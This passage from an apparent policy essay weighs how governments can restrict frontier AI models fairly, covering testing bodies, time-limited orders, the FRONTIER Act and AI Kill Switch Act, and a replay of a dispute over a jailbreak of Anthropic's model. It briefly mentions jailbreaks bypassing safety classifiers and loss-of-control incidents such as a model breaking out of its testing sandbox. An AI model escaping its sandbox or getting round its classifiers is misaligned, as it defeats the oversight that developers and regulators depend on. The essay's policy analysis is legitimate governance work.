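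The main objection is that unelected testers could stop an elected government from acting. This would be a serious problem if the testers were slow or wrong, but less so if they answered only a factual question, such as whether a jailbreak works, and left the response to elected officials.

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, which makes it harder to protect testers from political pressure. Congress could put testers in the legislative branch, where the Government Accountability Office (GAO) already audits federal agencies under a head whom the president cannot fire. A testing body there could not issue orders, but testing doesn't require that power.

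### Demands tied to a written finding

Written records can be useful for accountability. Emil Michael's memorandum on Anthropic let Judge Lin check the Pentagon's claims, whereas the June letter contained no technical details that anyone could test.

A finding can be accurate and still serve as a pretext. China's market regulator had good evidence against Alibaba, but it opened the case two months after Jack Ma's speech. A finding should therefore limit what officials can demand, as well as justify the demand. If officials had to explain how each demand would reduce the danger they had found, they could cite a jailbreak to require a better safeguard but not to make a company drop a lawsuit.

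Some evidence has to stay secret because readers could use a full description of a jailbreak to carry it out. But officials can give those details to the developer and a judge while publishing their conclusion, their demand and its legal basis.

### A second holder of the evidence

California's attorney general gave up some of his private leverage over OpenAI when he published its losses of control. The FDIC's inspector general checked the agency less publicly by criticising how it handled its crypto "pauses".

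A right to see evidence achieves little if nobody uses it. Congressional committees can obtain the FTC's files, but the president's party may control those committees, and a British committee struggled even to arrange a meeting with AISI. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that legislatures often lack both access and capacity. The paper is about the government's own use of AI, but two of its proposals would also help here. One would give GAO more capacity to audit AI in national security, and the other would let whistleblowers in that field talk to Congress.

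Each additional person who reads a company's secrets might leak them or use them to put pressure on the company. It is therefore safer for the agency that holds them to share them with an auditor or a judge than with another agency that can impose its own sanctions.

### A judge who can act within days

Courts can be too slow to help. Anthropic won its injunction against the Pentagon 17 days after it sued, but Commerce lifted the June controls before any reported ruling on them, and the NRA's case against Vullo never reached trial.

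In an emergency, officials can't wait 17 days to stop a model that is helping attackers, and few judges can evaluate a jailbreak without expert help. American judges can already issue a temporary restraining order in an urgent dispute between private parties without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Congress could give officials a similar power to act first, provided they had to defend the decision in court soon afterwards.

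### The same standard for every developer

The FTC sent its October document demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day, and the European Commission reportedly wrote to more than 30 companies. Requests this broad are harder to see as punishment. In June, by contrast, Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

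Equal treatment can also spread a bad practice. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later, it treated the two rivals more alike, but it also extended its control over releases to another company without a statute authorizing it.

In a policy framework published with Amodei's essay, Anthropic (2026) proposes that models with equivalent capabilities should meet the same standards, and that an agency should not favour or penalize a developer for unrelated reasons. The same standard can still lead to tighter restrictions on a more capable model, because that model can do more harm. An agency could follow this proposal by trying the same tasks on comparable models before restricting any of them. In June, this would have tested Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Because there are so few developers, such a comparison would reveal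 more than statistics on how often each one is sanctioned.

### Restrictions that expire

The FDIC's open-ended crypto "pauses" are the best argument for time limits. Time limits can also push officials to act sooner than Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did.

A time limit does little to reduce the government's leverage if even a short restriction is very expensive for the developer. The controls on Anthropic lasted only 18 days, shorter than the limits in most current proposals. A model may also still be dangerous when a restriction expires, so officials need a way to renew it, but they should have to present current evidence each time.

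### Rasser's agency

Rasser would have Congress create an agency that met most of these conditions, although the same body would test models and restrict them. It would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, with outside validation and written findings. The government would bear the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. The remedy would depend on the danger:

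- **A narrow jailbreak:** the developer patches it and monitors use.
- **Moderate help to people who misuse the model:** the developer releases it under conditions, with narrower access and more detailed logs.
- **A dangerous ability behind safeguards that people can bypass:** the agency temporarily restricts the model, controls access to it and requires a fix.
- **An acute threat to national security:** the agency issues an emergency order, begins a classified review and involves other agencies.

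Graded remedies would reduce informational leverage. The hypothetical developer from earlier sections would concede up to $380 million to avoid a 40% chance of a $950 million delay. If the law allowed only a patch and monitoring for its jailbreak, at a hypothetical cost of $30 million, the developer would concede at most $12 million to avoid the same chance. The agency could restore some of the lost deterrence by applying the smaller remedy every time. The developer would then be certain to pay $30 million, and an official who offered to overlook the flaw could get no more than that in return.

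Specialist agencies can come to serve the companies they oversee. Rasser would reduce this danger with fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders, rules on conflicts of interest, competing private evaluators, and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. GAO would review the agency, and Congress would have to renew it periodically. Rasser argues the risk of capture would still be lower than in June, when a competitor's private report led to a shutdown.

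That is probably right about any single decision. But a permanent agency would give companies somebody to lobby every day, and after *Slaughter*, fixed terms are a weak defence against the president. The agency would also need much more money than the current testing centre. Rasser cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year, more than five times the current centre's 2026 funding.

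### Amodei's blocking power

Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft. He wants the government to be able to block or withdraw a model that fails independent tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could increase the other three risks. He also argues that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments.

Anthropic's framework offers several ways to limit the blocking power. An agency might need a court to order any remedy. In an emergency it could act first, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another option would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation, or on a finding of significant catastrophic risk by the developer or an independent evaluator. The agency's own opinion of the risk would not be enough. Nor would Amazon's report have been,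 because Amazon competes with Anthropic and invests in it, so it is not an independent evaluator.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The framework exempts developers with modest revenue and research budgets, which counts against that charge. But it favours developers in at least one respect, because, like California's law, it requires them to report a loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed.

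### Conner's override and Cato's limits on sanctions

In his article for the Center for American Progress, Conner would let the executive restrict a model for a limited time, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. He would apply these checks "regardless of the authority used". Officials used procurement law against Anthropic in February and export law in June, so a new AI statute would do little if they could avoid its limits by relying on an older law.

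Congress has limited power to cancel an executive restriction because the president can veto the attempt. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress must follow the normal procedure for making a law to cancel an executive decision. In 2019, President Trump vetoed a resolution that would have ended his declared emergency at the Mexican border, and Congress failed to override the veto. Congress would have more power if restrictions expired unless it approved them.

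Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, have focused on the government's power to punish. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, treats the June order as an arbitrary use of power that singled out one company. Londoño (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and endangers constitutionally protected expression. Londoño also considers limits on the government to be as urgent as limits on the companies.

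This approach deals with cases like the Pentagon dispute, in which officials needed no secret. Limits on sanctions would also reduce the value of any secret officials held. But limits alone would not help anyone stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an emergency power with several of these safeguards. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The power would work as follows:

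1. The commerce secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and issues a provisional order to restrict it. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. Four committees of Congress receive the order and its basis within three days.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary must hand over the information behind the order, justify it, and decide within 30 days of the request.
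4. The provisional order expires after 45 days at the latest. The secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
5. The secretary publishes the final order, with redactions, and the developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington.

The bill defines catastrophic risk by the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's law. Officials would struggle to prove that a narrow jailbreak created such a risk if it revealed only minor, known flaws.

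The bill is weaker on independent review. With one exception, no court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it. Commerce could therefore have imposed and lifted its 18 days of controls on Anthropic without a judge examining them. The secretary who issued the order would also decide the challenge, so the hearing would not provide independent review. A new under secretary for AI security would receive incident reports and license private evaluators, but the secretary would appoint that official and could overrule their advice.

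According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. They might evade the rule by calling the danger an ordinary national security threat and using export law again. Conner's proposal would also cover that case.

The bill does better at ensuring that more than one authority holds the evidence. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports. A loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, this would cover any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. A state could sue over a violation, but it would have to pause its case if the federal attorney general sued over the same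 violation. An administration could use this rule to protect a favoured company by delaying a state's case.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a separate bill on 23 July, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

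Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports a maximum penalty of $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order. At that rate, a company that defied an order for 18 days, the length of the June controls, could have owed $360 million.

Accounts differ on when the secretary could act. Lieu's office says the power covers a system that "can cause" catastrophic harm, while Tom's Hardware describes a deployed model that causes it. Almost any frontier model could cause such harm in some circumstances, so the first definition would let the secretary largely choose which models to target. The bill also conflicts with the FRONTIER Act, because it gives an emergency power to Homeland Security, while the FRONTIER Act would make Commerce's procedure the only federal route for addressing imminent catastrophic risks.

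LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 6 August, Lieu urged Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act this year (Office of Rep. Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first. The next Congress may want stricter rules, but Londoño points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto. A president is unlikely to welcome a law that mainly limits presidential power.

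### The June dispute under Rasser's rules

Suppose that Rasser's agency had existed, with enough staff, before Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The dispute might have gone like this:

1. **10 May:** The 30-day review begins. Anthropic shows the agency's testers how its classifiers, which screen out dangerous requests, work and where they fail. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, describes "agonising rounds of negotiation" in which Anthropic had to demonstrate this to officials before they accepted Fable's release. Under Rasser's rules the demonstration would be part of a scheduled review that ended in written findings.
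2. **Thursday 11 June:** Amazon reports its jailbreak to the agency, which begins a 72-hour emergency review. The testers already know how the model normally behaves, so they only have to check one specific claim.
3. **Sunday 14 June:** The agency decides whether the jailbreak works and how much it adds to what an attacker could already do. If Anthropic's account is right, the company has to patch the flaw and monitor use, and Fable stays online. If the administration's account is right, the agency temporarily restricts access. It has no need to single out foreigners, because it isn't using export law.
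4. **By 14 July:** An independent evaluator checks the result, and the agency issues a full written determination. If it misses the deadline, the restriction lapses. Anthropic can challenge the determination in court.

The biggest change under Rasser's rules would have been in the evidence. Testers with no stake in either company would have examined the jailbreak by Sunday, and their finding would have determined the remedy. Before lifting the controls, Commerce also made Anthropic promise to cooperate on future models. Under the rules, officials would have had to show that this promise addressed the flaw.

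The time limit would have changed little, because it would have allowed a restriction to last into July, longer than the actual one did. With the review, Fable would probably have stayed online until Sunday evening, about two days longer than it did. If the administration was right about the danger, attackers could have used the jailbreak during those two days. The agency could have shortened the delay by going straight to an emergency order, but then it would have acted before anyone had validated Amazon's claim.

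Much would still depend on officials' good faith. Distinguishing "moderate" help from a high-risk ability takes judgement, and a hostile agency head could choose the harsher category. A friendly one could decide that a report about a favoured company did not warrant an emergency review. The president could probably dismiss an agency head who reached an unwelcome conclusion. Rasser also does not say whether a developer could see the evidence against it during the first 72 hours, so Congress would have to add that right.

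Amazon's chief executive could still have called a cabinet secretary instead of the agency. Unless Congress stopped officials from using export law for this purpose, Commerce could also have sent its letter on Friday afternoon, while the testers were still at work.
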